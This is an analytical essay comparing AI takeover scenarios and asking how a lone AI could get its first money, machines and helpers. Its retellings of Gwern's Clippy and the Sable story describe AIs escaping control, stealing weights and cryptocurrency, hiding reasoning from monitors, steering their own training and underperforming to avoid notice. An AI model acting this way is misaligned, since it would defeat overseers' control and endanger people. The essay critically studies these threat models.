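# Could an AI Take Over Starting from Nothing? Money, Machines and Helpers in Lone-AI Scenarios

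## What it means for an AI to start from nothing

In the literature on AI risk, an AI takeover is an event in which an AI system seizes control of humanity's future against humanity's will. Writers have proposed many routes to takeover, and a good number of them begin with an AI program running on a company's computer. The program has an internet connection but no bank account, body or allies, and the company can switch it off at any time. However, it is very clever and is pursuing something its makers never intended. The question is whether it can become powerful by being clever.

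*Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a post on the forum LessWrong from 2014 or earlier, asked readers how an AI with only an internet-connected computer might gain control of physical resources on a large scale, or of the means to manufacture things. The organisers preferred plans that relied on technology normal scientists would expect within fifteen years, so they wanted little advanced nanotechnology or quantum computing. They also accepted partial plans, such as a way to take over a self-driving car through the internet, because these might fit into a larger scheme.

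*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) repeats the standard explanation for why the program would gather resources. An AI may pick up intermediate goals on the way to its final goal, and these tend to include getting resources such as money, whatever the final goal is, because money makes nearly every goal easier to reach. This explanation doesn't cover how the AI would get those resources.

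### The terms

A *lone seed scenario* is a takeover story in which one AI, acting for itself, begins with almost no resources and builds up power alone. This excludes a dictator who uses AI as a weapon, because that AI is not acting for itself, and an AI that a government has already given control of its missiles, because that AI starts with substantial resources. "Alone" means only that the AI has no allies at the outset. It may hire, trick or persuade any number of people along the way.

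The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone who has them and suitable machines can run the model. *Compute* is computing power, which today comes mostly from specialised chips (GPUs) in data centres. An *AI agent* is an AI model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it take a series of actions by itself. The program in the opening case has to be an agent, or at least be in conversation with people who will act on what it writes.

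A *seed AI* is an initial AI program that can improve its own design and so become far more capable than the program its makers wrote. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described it as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He expected such a program to be very weak at first. He saw a chicken-and-egg limit on using an AI's intelligence to build that same AI, and he thought the early program would have to work on small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that the programmers supplied. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Seed AI* describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", which leaves out the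 programmers who do much of the early work in Yudkowsky's account.

*Recursive self-improvement* is an AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier. The journalist Derek Thompson describes it as a model that builds a better model, which then builds a better one still. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) trace the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the result an "intelligence explosion". They also describe an opposing effect. Researchers, human or artificial, tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further one may be harder than the last. Whether the process speeds up or gradually stops depends on which effect is larger. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected the rate of improvement to be high, though they granted that it is hard to estimate.

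A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain of interest. It would not necessarily have a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in power so large that nobody can stop its holder from getting its way. Such a lead also depends on how powerful everyone else is. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

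The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call "intelligence" a slippery concept and propose splitting it into capability and power. The opening question then becomes whether an AI with great capability and no power can use its capability to gain power. Anyone who uses "superintelligent" to mean both has already assumed that it can.

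### Owned, inherited and available resources

No AI in these scenarios starts with literally nothing. It has at least some abilities or some connection to the outside world. It therefore helps to sort what an AI has at the start into categories, and a human example shows how.

A doctor arrives in a rich city with no savings and no home or relatives there. People would usually say she is starting from nothing, which is true of her property. But she has a medical degree, which took years of teaching that other people organised and, in many countries, largely paid for. The city also has hospitals with vacancies, landlords who let rooms by the month, and banks that will open an account for her once she has papers. She may be comfortably off within a few years, thanks to her medical school and the city as well as her talent.

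*Owned* resources are what the AI controls at the start. *Inherited* resources are what its makers put into it. *Available* resources are what people and organizations will sell it, lend it or fail to protect.

| | The doctor | The AI on the company's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | Nothing | Nothing |
| Inherited | Medical training | The abilities stored in its weights |
| Available | Hospital jobs, rooms to rent, a bank | Servers for hire, people who do paid work online, badly protected computers |

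"From nothing" always means owning nothing. It never means having inherited nothing, or having nothing within reach.

The program uses the computer it runs on, but the company controls that computer and can cut the program off, so the machine is only on loan. The weights are harder to classify. They hold the abilities the AI inherited from its makers, but they are a file on somebody else's disk. The doctor takes her training with her when she leaves a job, whereas the AI cannot take its abilities elsewhere until it has copied the file and found other machines with enough compute to run it. The doctor can also sign a lease in her own name and take an employer to court over unpaid wages, which the AI cannot do, so the comparison is useful only for sorting resources.

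Suppose the plane had instead left her on an uninhabited island. She would still have her training and own nothing, but her prospects would be dreadful. Barack and Jaegle (2022) defend a general version of this point as the thesis of extended intelligence. On this view, intelligence is the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and it belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language, technology and other agents. If the context changes, the agent will generally no longer perform as well. The thesis favours neither side in the argument over takeover. It counts against crediting an AI's success to its mind alone, but also against picturing the AI as isolated, since a program with an internet connection has a large part of the human economy as its context.

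Writers who believe an AI could take over often mention the resources it would rely on, if only in passing. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues thought a superintelligent AI could remake its surroundings if it could reach "pervasive data networks and autonomous robotics". They also thought that by the time somebody wrote the software for powerful AI, there might be "a glut of hardware" on which to run many copies at high speed. People have to build the networks, robots and spare hardware before an AI can use them.

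So the same AI would have more to work with in some decades than in others. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the longer AIs take to become smart, the more robots there will be for a smart one to take over (*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). But a decisive strategic advantage can also become harder to gain over that time, because it is an advantage over the world as it then stands, and a world with more robots and data centres is also richer and better equipped.

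### Three claims that writers run together

"An AI could start from nothing and take over" contains at least three claims, which call for different evidence.

- Self-support: an AI could support itself. It could get hold of enough money or machines to keep running without its makers.
- Growth: an AI could grow large. Through *bootstrapping*, which means using a small first gain (money, access, a helper) to obtain the next, larger one, it could come to hold resources on the scale of a big company or a state.
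- Overpowering: an AI could defeat humanity, including those people who know what is happening and are trying to stop it.

For the doctor, the equivalents would be paying her rent, building a chain of hospitals, and taking over the country. If she paid her rent for a year, nobody would conclude that she could take over the country. Similarly, evidence that an AI can support itself is not evidence that it could overpower humanity. If an AI agent one day earns enough to pay for its own servers, that will remove one reason to doubt the lone seed scenario, but the other reasons will remain.

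A little arithmetic shows the size of the gap. For a story that passes through all three stages, the probability of the whole is

P(self-support) × P(growth, given self-support) × P(overpowering, given growth).

As an invented example, someone who gives self-support a 50 per cent chance and each of the two later steps a 10 per cent chance gets 0.5 per cent for the whole story. If an experiment then convinces this person that self-support is certain, the estimate doubles to 1 per cent, but nearly all of the doubt remains because it was mainly about the later steps. Someone who gives each later step a 90 per cent chance would end up at 81 per cent after the same experiment, which cannot settle which of them is right.

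*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a similar warning in a different notation. It defines a capability–control gap

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. The quantities are schematic and nobody has a unit for them. The gap grows whenever AI capability rises faster than control does. Yet if G moves from −10 to −5, control is still ahead, and the paper accordingly cautions that a widening gap does not by itself establish inadequate control or catastrophe. It adds a caution in the other direction, which is that AI need not surpass humans across the board to cause serious trouble. More limited systems can be hard to control once people use them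 at sufficient scale or connect them to decisions that matter.

Not every takeover story depends on every claim in the ladder. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even AIs of human ability could win, by quickly coming to rival human civilisation in total population and resources. His argument depends on that growth, so good evidence that AIs could not grow large would undermine it. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Such an AI could stay poor until it took over, so its failure to build a business empire would not be reassuring. However, this scenario depends far more on what the AI can do with a laboratory and two helpers.

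Overpowering humanity can also mean either destroying civilisation or ruling it. According to the entry on decisive strategic advantage, domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. An AI that wrecked the world and perished with it would have overpowered humanity without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage.

### The two camps

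Some writers, including Yudkowsky and Soares, hold that a sufficiently intelligent AI can obtain whatever else it lacks, so starting without property hardly matters. Others, notably Narayanan and Kapoor, hold that intelligence is only one ingredient of power and that the rest comes through institutions, physical work and time. Some of them accuse the first group of "thinkism", the writer Kevin Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems.

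The two sides tend to start from opposite positions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that being on a computer with an internet connection "isn't much of a limitation", because the AI can do from there whatever a remote worker or a hacker could do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain lies between increases in AI capability and effects on society.

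*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps. Two of the pessimists' chains, at least in the study's condensed form, leave out how the AI gets its first dollar or its first machine. In one, attributed to four speakers, AI surpasses human intelligence, a far more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and humans therefore cannot control AI. The other, attributed to twelve speakers, runs from misaligned superintelligence to human extinction and includes "resource acquisition" as something the AI comes to want.

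## How the best-known takeover stories get their first money, machines and helpers

A short argument for AI takeover can leave out how the AI gets its first money and machines, but a step-by-step story has to include it. Five such stories come up often in debates about takeover, the earliest from the 2000s and the latest from 2025. Over that time, the writers changed their minds a good deal about the AI's first moves but much less about its last ones.

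### Proteins by post

The earliest version appears in "Why Work Toward the Singularity", an essay from the Singularity Institute that Kevin Kelly quoted when he attacked thinkism. In the essay, a new superhuman AI first gets hardware by taking over the internet's idle computing power within hours. It uses those machines to work out how to design proteins that fold into whatever shape it wants, then orders some from laboratories that sell them online.

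Yudkowsky (2006) gave the story its standard form in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2008. After solving the protein problem, the AI emails its designs to laboratories that make DNA to order. It finds one person on the internet who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into receiving the parcels and mixing the contents. This produces a crude molecular machine that takes instructions. The AI uses it to build better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom.

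Yudkowsky estimated that the whole sequence would take about a week, much of it spent waiting for delivery. Some laboratories already advertised a 72-hour turnaround. He assumed an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, which by his count would fit 19,500 years of thinking into that week. He supposed it might well come up with a better plan than his.

He called the plan "strictly something I am thinking of" and did not offer it as a forecast. He wanted to defend the more general idea that an AI would chain its abilities together, much as an intruder combines several minor flaws to get full control of a computer, and would try another route if one failed. Every route would lead towards what he called rapid infrastructure, a means of acting on the physical world very quickly and on a large scale. An AI with this would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

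The plan needs only one helper, but none of its steps brings in money. Someone has to pay the laboratories, and the helper too unless the AI uses blackmail instead. The plan depends almost entirely on solving the protein problem, and critics dispute whether thought alone could solve the version of it that the story requires.

### Bostrom's four phases

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) replaced the single plan with a general outline, which *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group, summarizes. Researchers first make a seed AI, which becomes a superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. It then prepares in secret by drawing up a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping from human control. It begins to act openly once it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

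Bostrom's AI gets its money, outside machines and helpers during the covert phase. It may persuade its keepers to give it an internet connection, or get out by hacking, and then spread to other computers. It may raise funds through legal or illegal business and spend them on computing power, data and services. For physical work, it can take control of robots and automated laboratories or persuade people to act for it. Bostrom does not choose among these methods, though he retells Yudkowsky's laboratory story as an example. In a passage quoted in a reader's blog post, *Superintelligence* (2020), he argues that we can draw conclusions about such an AI "without knowing anything about the detailed means", at least if it has no intellectual peers and nobody has arranged effective safety measures beforehand.

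Bostrom's AI is already superintelligent by the time it needs its first dollar, and it may have several "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking, social manipulation and economic productivity. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with the economic superpower can easily get its first money, but only because Bostrom has already assumed it can do far more than that. The difficulty in this outline comes earlier, in the second phase, when the AI is improving itself on its makers' computers.

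### A public request for other routes

Katja Grace, a researcher working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted the *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* while Bostrom's book was still in preparation. She quoted Yudkowsky's steps as "one classic story" and asked what else an AI might do if it could not solve the protein problem. In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser planned for researchers to investigate how plausible each suggested mechanism was, check that none was hazardous to publish, and write them up in an academic style. They hoped the list would help people block particular routes, and they expected others to take AI risk more seriously if they could read about conceivable scenarios instead of abstract models.

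These aims call for different lists, because someone planning defences wants the likeliest routes, however dull, while a vivid but unlikely route may persuade more people. Readers noticed this tension at once, and one called the post a request for scary stories. A commenter from MIRI's own leadership also objected that such stories fix people's attention on memorable scenarios that probably won't happen, which makes them think they understand the future better than they do.

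Many of the scenarios in the post's 123 comments began with computer break-ins. In the version its author thought most likely, the AI searches each computer it breaks into for ways to break into more, until it reaches a large software company and can send out its own code as an official update.

Other readers preferred plans in which the AI earned its money honestly. One of them proposed keeping magic out of the exercise by limiting the AI to skills that some human has had, though it could use them without tiring and in many places at once. Under this rule, money and machines seemed fairly easy to get. The AI could do freelance jobs online, take payment electronically and rent servers, and the main obstacle would be clients who wanted to see a face. Physical work seemed harder to arrange. The commenter could imagine the AI gathering gullible people into a secret society, but the plan as a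 whole seemed no less magical than nanotechnology, even though plenty of people know how to do each step.

In some answers, people gave the AI power, so it didn't need to steal or escape. It might give such good advice that everyone who followed it got ahead, or companies might give AIs control of resources for fear that their competitors would do so first. One reader suggested that an AI need not hurry and could wait fifty years for the technology it wanted.

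One sceptic wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI sells arithmetic over the telephone, outdoes every human clerk, takes over the accounts of all the big companies and ends up ruling the world. The plot works because nobody else ever gets the new tool, whereas in reality calculating machines became cheap and widespread.

Another reader estimated that an AI that captured the entire market in high-speed share trading would make perhaps one or two billion dollars a year, compared with a world economy the reader put at 85 trillion dollars.

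A third pointed out that the US National Security Agency (NSA) already has thousands of clever people, huge computing resources and a stock of software flaws, and asked why an AI could carry out these plans if the NSA could not. The reply was that the NSA cannot multiply its staff by taking over computers, and that its staff would refuse to stray very far from their official mission. That is fair, but it makes the story depend less on the AI's cleverness and more on its ability to copy itself, which requires machines.

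Nobody tested these suggestions, and most of the people making them were amateurs. Still, both the freelance work and the chain of break-ins appeared again in better-known stories.

### Piecework and films

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omega team, a secret group inside a large company. The team builds Prometheus, an AI that is particularly good at programming other AIs, and keeps it off the internet. Prometheus redesigns itself several times, and the team then puts it to work earning money.

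The first income comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Prometheus writes simpler programs that can do the tasks, and the Omegas run these on rented cloud servers. The work pays more than the servers cost, so the Omegas can spend their earnings on more servers until they begin to run out of tasks. They then turn to making animated films and series, which need no actors or sets. The profits pay for companies that sell new technology, whose real owner the public does not know, and later for news media and political influence. The Omegas eventually control the world without having fought for it.

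Of the five stories, this one explains the first money in the most ordinary terms, because Prometheus has helpers before it has money. The Omegas open the accounts, sign the contracts and decide what to sell, so Prometheus never has to find a stranger on the internet to act for it. But the Omegas are also its owners, and Prometheus is working for them, so this is not a lone seed scenario. Tegmark turns to that case later in the book, where he imagines ways for Prometheus to break out, such as winning over a member of the team.

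### A week in the life of Clippy

Eight years after Grace, Yitz (2022) asked the same forum for much the same thing in *List of concrete hypotheticals for AI takeover?*, and one reply linked to a new short story. In that story, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern set out to describe a very fast takeover using only kinds of neural network and training effects that researchers already knew about.

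A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an experiment and goes out to the bars. The experiment breeds AI programs by trial and error on many kinds of tasks. Some tasks use live websites, so the makers deliberately give the AI internet access from the start. Its training text includes an old discussion of an evil AI named Clippy. The program comes to suspect that it is Clippy, works out that Clippy would collect an enormous reward by seizing the computers that hand out rewards, and starts to act as Clippy would.

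Clippy first gets a machine to run on by breaking into a badly written website and copying its weights to the cloud server behind it. The copy is fifty terabytes, but MoogleBook's alarm for large transfers does not go off, and the researcher is asleep. Clippy runs very slowly on the new machine until it uses standard hacking tools to take over some others.

Clippy then gets its first money by finding a mathematical flaw in a new cryptocurrency worth a few billion dollars, which lets it create undetectable coins. It sells them before traders notice and has several hundred million dollars by the weekend. It spends this on all the cloud computing it can get. Big orders require a conversation with a sales representative, so Clippy makes video calls with an artificial face. It also buys through human go-betweens and pays some computer owners to give it access.

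At this stage the AI is spending 50 million dollars an hour. If "several hundred million" means 400 million, the money lasts eight hours. The AI considers running an outsourcing firm or trading shares, but rejects both as too slow. Instead, it finds a flaw in widely used software and takes over about a billion devices. Later it steals another half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the employees of a games company.

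Clippy uses its billion devices to start quarrels on social media that keep security experts busy, wreck a government AI that has noticed it, and train a stronger successor, all at the same time. The successor is ready by the time people shut down large parts of the internet, about a week after the escape. The story then moves on to swarms of tiny machines that destroy humanity.

Clippy hurries because it does not know whether anyone has noticed its escape. While it has only one copy, a single shutdown would destroy it, so it gives up a slower, stealthier plan. Gwern calls this its biggest mistake, since nobody was looking. A 2014 reply to Grace had described nearly the same choice, in which an escaped AI could hide, pass itself off as an ordinary botnet, or grab computers as fast as possible.

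This AI is much less capable than Bostrom's when it starts to steal. It is an excellent programmer, but only the successor matches the best human minds in almost every ability, and by then Clippy already holds the money and the devices. Clippy needs luck in place of the genius that the AIs in the earlier stories had. Some of that luck is replaceable, since Clippy could have searched for a flaw in another cryptocurrency if the first had been sound. But if the alarm had worked, it might have ended the takeover on the first night.

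### Sable

In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI has a great deal of hardware before it does anything. A company called Galvanic gives its new model, Sable, a large set of mathematics problems and lets it think about them on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects the book's figures. Sable thinks in long strings of numbers and produces a hundred strings per second on each GPU, or more than a trillion over the sixteen hours. If each string were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

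That is close to the 19,500 years in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter. There the years came from the speed of one mind, whereas Sable gets them because Galvanic pays for a vast number of chips that work in parallel, "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories".

Sable first gains privacy. Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape and has tested its methods on earlier models. But as Sable thinks about how to think, its thoughts drift into something like a new language, and the method that should have alerted Galvanic fails. Sable then gains influence over its own training. It knows that Galvanic will adjust it the next day based on its answers, so it repeats the thoughts it wants to keep while solving some of the problems. It wants the adjustment to strengthen those thoughts along with its mathematical ability. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but holds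 back because a proof would attract attention.

Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic's systems. The company is preparing a smaller version of the model, and the copies replace the smaller model's weights with a set Sable has chosen. Sable also makes versions of itself that follow orders and excel in one narrow field, including one that specializes in biomedicine. A global pandemic follows. Sable's first helpers are Galvanic's engineers, who don't know they are helping, and other versions of Sable.

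The careers charity 80,000 Hours retold the story in a 40-minute video on its channel AI in Context. *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) announced the video as 80,000 Hours' own "spin" on the scenario. The video cuts several plot points to save time, including the separate waves of the pandemic, and brings Sable closer to existing language models. Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind, and retrains its own weights directly. AI in Context meant to show that more capable versions of current technology might be dangerous enough without a breakthrough in design, not to criticize the book. The changes make the technology more believable, but reasoning in words makes Sable's secrecy less plausible, because a company can read words more easily than strings of numbers.

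### What recurs and what has changed

| Story | First money | First machines | First helpers | Time taken | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute; Yudkowsky | None described | Idle computers on the internet | Mail-order laboratories and one person who mixes the parcels | About a week | Molecular nanotechnology |
| Bostrom | Legal or illegal business online | Its makers' computers, then others on the internet | Keepers and collaborators whom it persuades | Left open | Open action after secret preparation |
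| Tegmark | Online piecework, then films | The company's own, then rented servers | The Omega team, from the start | Days to the first money, far longer to world power | Control of media and politics |
| Gwern | A flaw in a cryptocurrency | Somebody else's cloud server | Deceived sales staff, go-betweens and computer owners whom it pays | About a week | A billion captured devices, a stronger successor, then swarms of tiny machines |
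| Yudkowsky and Soares | None needed at first, because Galvanic pays | Galvanic's 200,000 GPUs | Unwitting engineers and other versions of Sable | Sixteen hours of planning, then much longer | A global pandemic |

In every row, the AI does its early work on machines that somebody else built, and it or its owners can prepare for a while before the public understands what is happening. Most of the AIs also rely on people who do not know whom they are working for. The person who mixes the parcels may believe a cover story, Gwern's sales staff think they are talking to a customer, and Galvanic's engineers think they are improving a product. Tegmark's core team knows, but the people who watch its films do not.

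The AI's first steps have become more modest. In stories from the 2000s, it had to solve a great scientific problem before it could do anything else. Tegmark's AI starts with tasks that websites pay people pennies to do, and Gwern's starts with a kind of theft that human criminals had already carried out many times. These newer openings require less intelligence, so a reader who doubts that anyone will soon build a superintelligence can still take them seriously.

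The endings of the later stories are no easier to believe. Swarms of tiny machines and an engineered pandemic are about as hard to accept as molecular nanotechnology was, and Tegmark's bloodless victory requires unprecedented business and political success. Of the three claims, the later stories make self-support much easier to believe and describe growth in more detail. Overpowering humanity still depends on an enormous advance late in the plot, after the AI has become far more capable than it was when it earned or stole its first dollar.

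The AI's starting point also changes in later stories. Yudkowsky's early AI could be running on almost any computer with an internet connection. Tegmark, Gwern, and Yudkowsky and Soares all start their stories inside a company with money to spend. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* does too, opening its takeover story with an AI company called Magma training a powerful model. Gwern's AI, Clippy, leaves its company on the first night and needs hundreds of millions of dollars to replace the hardware it left behind, so it puts its early effort into stealing and buying what it needs. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, can use hardware on that scale for free as long as its company, Galvanic, does not monitor it too closely, so it puts its early effort into avoiding detection.

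## The resources the stories take for granted

Sable's 200,000 GPUs are an obvious resource, but all five stories also depend on things their writers mention only in passing, such as couriers, failed alarms and everything people have put on the internet. Critics call this smuggling. They argue that the AI seems to start from nothing only because the writer has already supplied most of what it needs, and that readers then attribute other people's work to the AI's intelligence.

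In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), Alexander Kruel used a parable to criticize stories that take an AI's resources for granted. Kruel, who doubted that the Singularity Institute deserved donations, asked readers to imagine sending a hundred leading scientists and military strategists back to ancient Rome. The group stands for an AI's initial resources, their machine guns for its supercomputer, and Rome for present-day society. The visitors might know exactly how a modern factory works, but they would not have one. Kruel thought they would run out of ammunition and the Romans would adapt.

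Readers replied with the example of the 530 Spaniards who attacked the Aztecs. Some of the Spaniards climbed a volcano to collect sulphur for gunpowder. Gwern, who later wrote the Clippy story, pointed out that the Romans had the ingredients for gunpowder too. Another commenter answered that the visitors could enslave a continent and still not make one computer processor. When somebody suggested that a fast AI could fit centuries of thought into a short time, someone replied that the visitors would need a century of other people's work, which thinking does not shorten.

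The parable is a stronger objection to the endings of the takeover stories than to their openings. The visitors' knowledge is useless because it concerns industries that Rome lacks. An AI trained on present-day writing knows about industries that exist and take orders. It faces the visitors' problem only when it wants something that nobody can make yet, such as molecular machines.

### Eight hidden items

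- Machines and electricity: in every story somebody else has paid for the AI's first computer, and growth requires more of both. A reader of Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wondered whether a superintelligent AI would have to spend a decade battling planning authorities for another 100 gigawatts.
- Knowledge from human writing: Kruel doubted that a Babylonian mathematician would discover modern physics if somebody uploaded him to a supercomputer. A model trained on physics textbooks does not have to. Clippy can use standard hacking tools because people invented them and wrote about them.
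- A network connection: without one, Yudkowsky's AI could not email a laboratory. It would first have to talk somebody into connecting it.
- Markets, couriers and laboratories: somebody has to accept a stranger's order, make the goods and deliver them. If the laboratories asked who the customer was and what the proteins were for, Yudkowsky's week might become much longer.
- Poorly defended targets: Clippy needs a badly written website and a flawed cryptocurrency. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that Sable might struggle to steal its own weights if AI companies tightened their security, or to start a pandemic if biology laboratories did.
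- Time unnoticed: Bostrom's AI needs an entire covert phase, and Clippy needs one night.
- No rival AI: an AI with equally capable competitors has to outwit them as well as the humans. Gwern does include a government AI, but Clippy wrecks it.
- No organised response: people who know that they are under attack can disconnect machines, freeze accounts and warn each other. In Gwern's story they do shut down much of the internet, but too late.

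If we give each item a probability and multiply, the result can depend on how finely we divide the list. Eight items at 90 per cent each come to 43 per cent, and a longer list would give a lower figure. Kruel multiplied five premises in this way, and Gwern objected that anyone can shrink a probability by splitting premises. For example, someone who never gives any premise more than 99 per cent can give two premises together at most 98 per cent. If they split each premise into three, the limit falls to 94 per cent, although nothing in the world has changed.

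Kruel accepted that he had double-counted. The correct method is to estimate how likely each item is given the ones before it. An AI with a network connection, for example, can very probably also reach markets and poorly defended targets. Some items can also replace others, since an AI that can buy computing power does not need to steal it.

### The regress

Kruel had already raised a deeper problem in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011). In most of the stories, the AI must become far more intelligent through recursive self-improvement. To do that, it needs more and better chips, which it must get from people without making its owners suspicious. An improved AI could do this easily, but the original has to get its first resources with the intelligence it already has, before self-improvement can help it. In the 2012 discussion, Kruel summarized the problem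 as an AI being unable to get the resources it needs in order to get resources.

People run into the same kind of loop. The doctor who arrives in a rich city with no money may find that the landlord requires proof of income, the hospital pays only into a bank account, and the bank requires an address. Each demand is reasonable, but together they shut her out. If a colleague lets her use his address for a month, she can meet all three. Even a small gain is enough if she can get it without already having the others.

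An AI is stuck only if every useful move requires more resources up front than it owns. If it owns nothing, a single useful move that requires nothing is enough to get it started. Whether it can start therefore depends on the useful move that needs the least, even if a typical move needs far more. An AI with inherited skills and the use of its makers' computer may have several moves that require nothing it owns, such as guessing a weak password or asking a grateful user for an account.

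The regress holds for an AI on an isolated computer whose keepers will do nothing for it, and for an AI that cannot do anything people would pay for or have failed to guard against, which fairly described AI in 2012. It can also recur later, whenever the next useful step requires more resources than the AI has collected so far, such as when it has a stolen password but needs a chip factory. Kruel added that even large sums are hard to use, because running companies with real people takes knowledge, feedback and a lot of time. He thought an AI could not build a new Intel or Apple behind false identities within a few years without its makers noticing. The economist Robin Hanson has related doubts about whether one small party can outgrow everyone else.

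Kruel objected that "taking over the internet" describes a result without explaining how the AI would achieve it. Gwern replied that the AI would do whatever was easiest, such as hacking computers. He did not think more detail would help, since a critic can find fault with any untried plan. But another commenter was asking only for a plan that was likely to work. He explained that he checks for cars before crossing a road but not for meteorites, though either could kill him. That standard is reasonable, and listing conceivable plans does not meet it.

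Kruel concluded that without advanced nanotechnology, the AI "would have to acquire new resources slowly", and he granted that an AI that already had such technology could take over the world. His objection is therefore about speed rather than impossibility. An AI that must gather resources with its starting abilities will take longer and deal with more people, which gives them more chances to notice it. Small gains can break the regress, but an AI that depends on them has to go unnoticed for a long time.

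### How later writers treat the step

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids much of this difficulty by arguing for something broader than a lone takeover. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts less weight than some writers do on recursive self-improvement and on one actor dominating the world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out his premises. One concerns AIs that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power "in today's world", such as research, strategy and persuasion. Another is that some of the power-seeking will scale "in aggregate" until it disempowers humanity. Many AIs can contribute to an aggregate, including AIs that people have already put in charge of valuable things. The phrase "today's world" also points to the hidden resources, because persuasion brings power only where somebody has something to give.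 The premises leave open how much access to money, machines and people any one AI would need.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) mostly assumes that AIs will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks what would follow for humans. He explains that some people expect this because AIs may come to outnumber humans and outperform them in many fields, and by then people will have handed them a great deal of power. But he calls even the longer arguments of Bostrom and Carlsmith "very far from decisive". Bales is open about his assumption, but his paper can't be cited as evidence that an AI with few resources could become powerful.

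The step is easier to miss in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Leonard Dung argues there that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and tries to, it will succeed. "Capable" then has to include having money, machines and helpers as well as intelligence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat obtaining power as a separate question from seeking it in *Artificial Intelligence*, which at least shows where evidence is needed.

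Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the view of AI as a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They distinguish capability from power, so in their view a cleverer AI does not automatically become more powerful. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, the owners of machines and laboratories will be monitoring how AIs use them.

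Other critics draw similar distinctions. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) separates an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general problem-solving ability that can draw on technology. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares merge understanding with acting by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world.

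Understanding AI's reviewer considers the step from intelligence to power the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Chess players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, but a rogue AI would start with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large corporations. The review also notes that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining significant political power. Their ideas needed a state's resources, which politicians continued to control. The example is good evidence that insight needs resources, but weaker evidence about takeover, because these scientists were not trying to seize power.

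The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the same step the book's strongest, but its reviewer imagines an AI that can do anything any human has ever done. Some humans have risen from poverty to rule countries, so such an AI can, by definition, gain power.

### Why using the economy is no cheat

When Kruel wrote that a smartphone takes a whole technological civilisation to produce, Gwern replied that this civilisation "exists and is there for the taking". A baker who opens a shop also relies on what already exists. She rents the premises, uses electricity from an existing power station, buys flour that other people grew and milled, and hires staff who learned to read at public expense. A writer can likewise fairly let an AI rent servers and order parcels, as long as he does not claim that it succeeded through intelligence alone.

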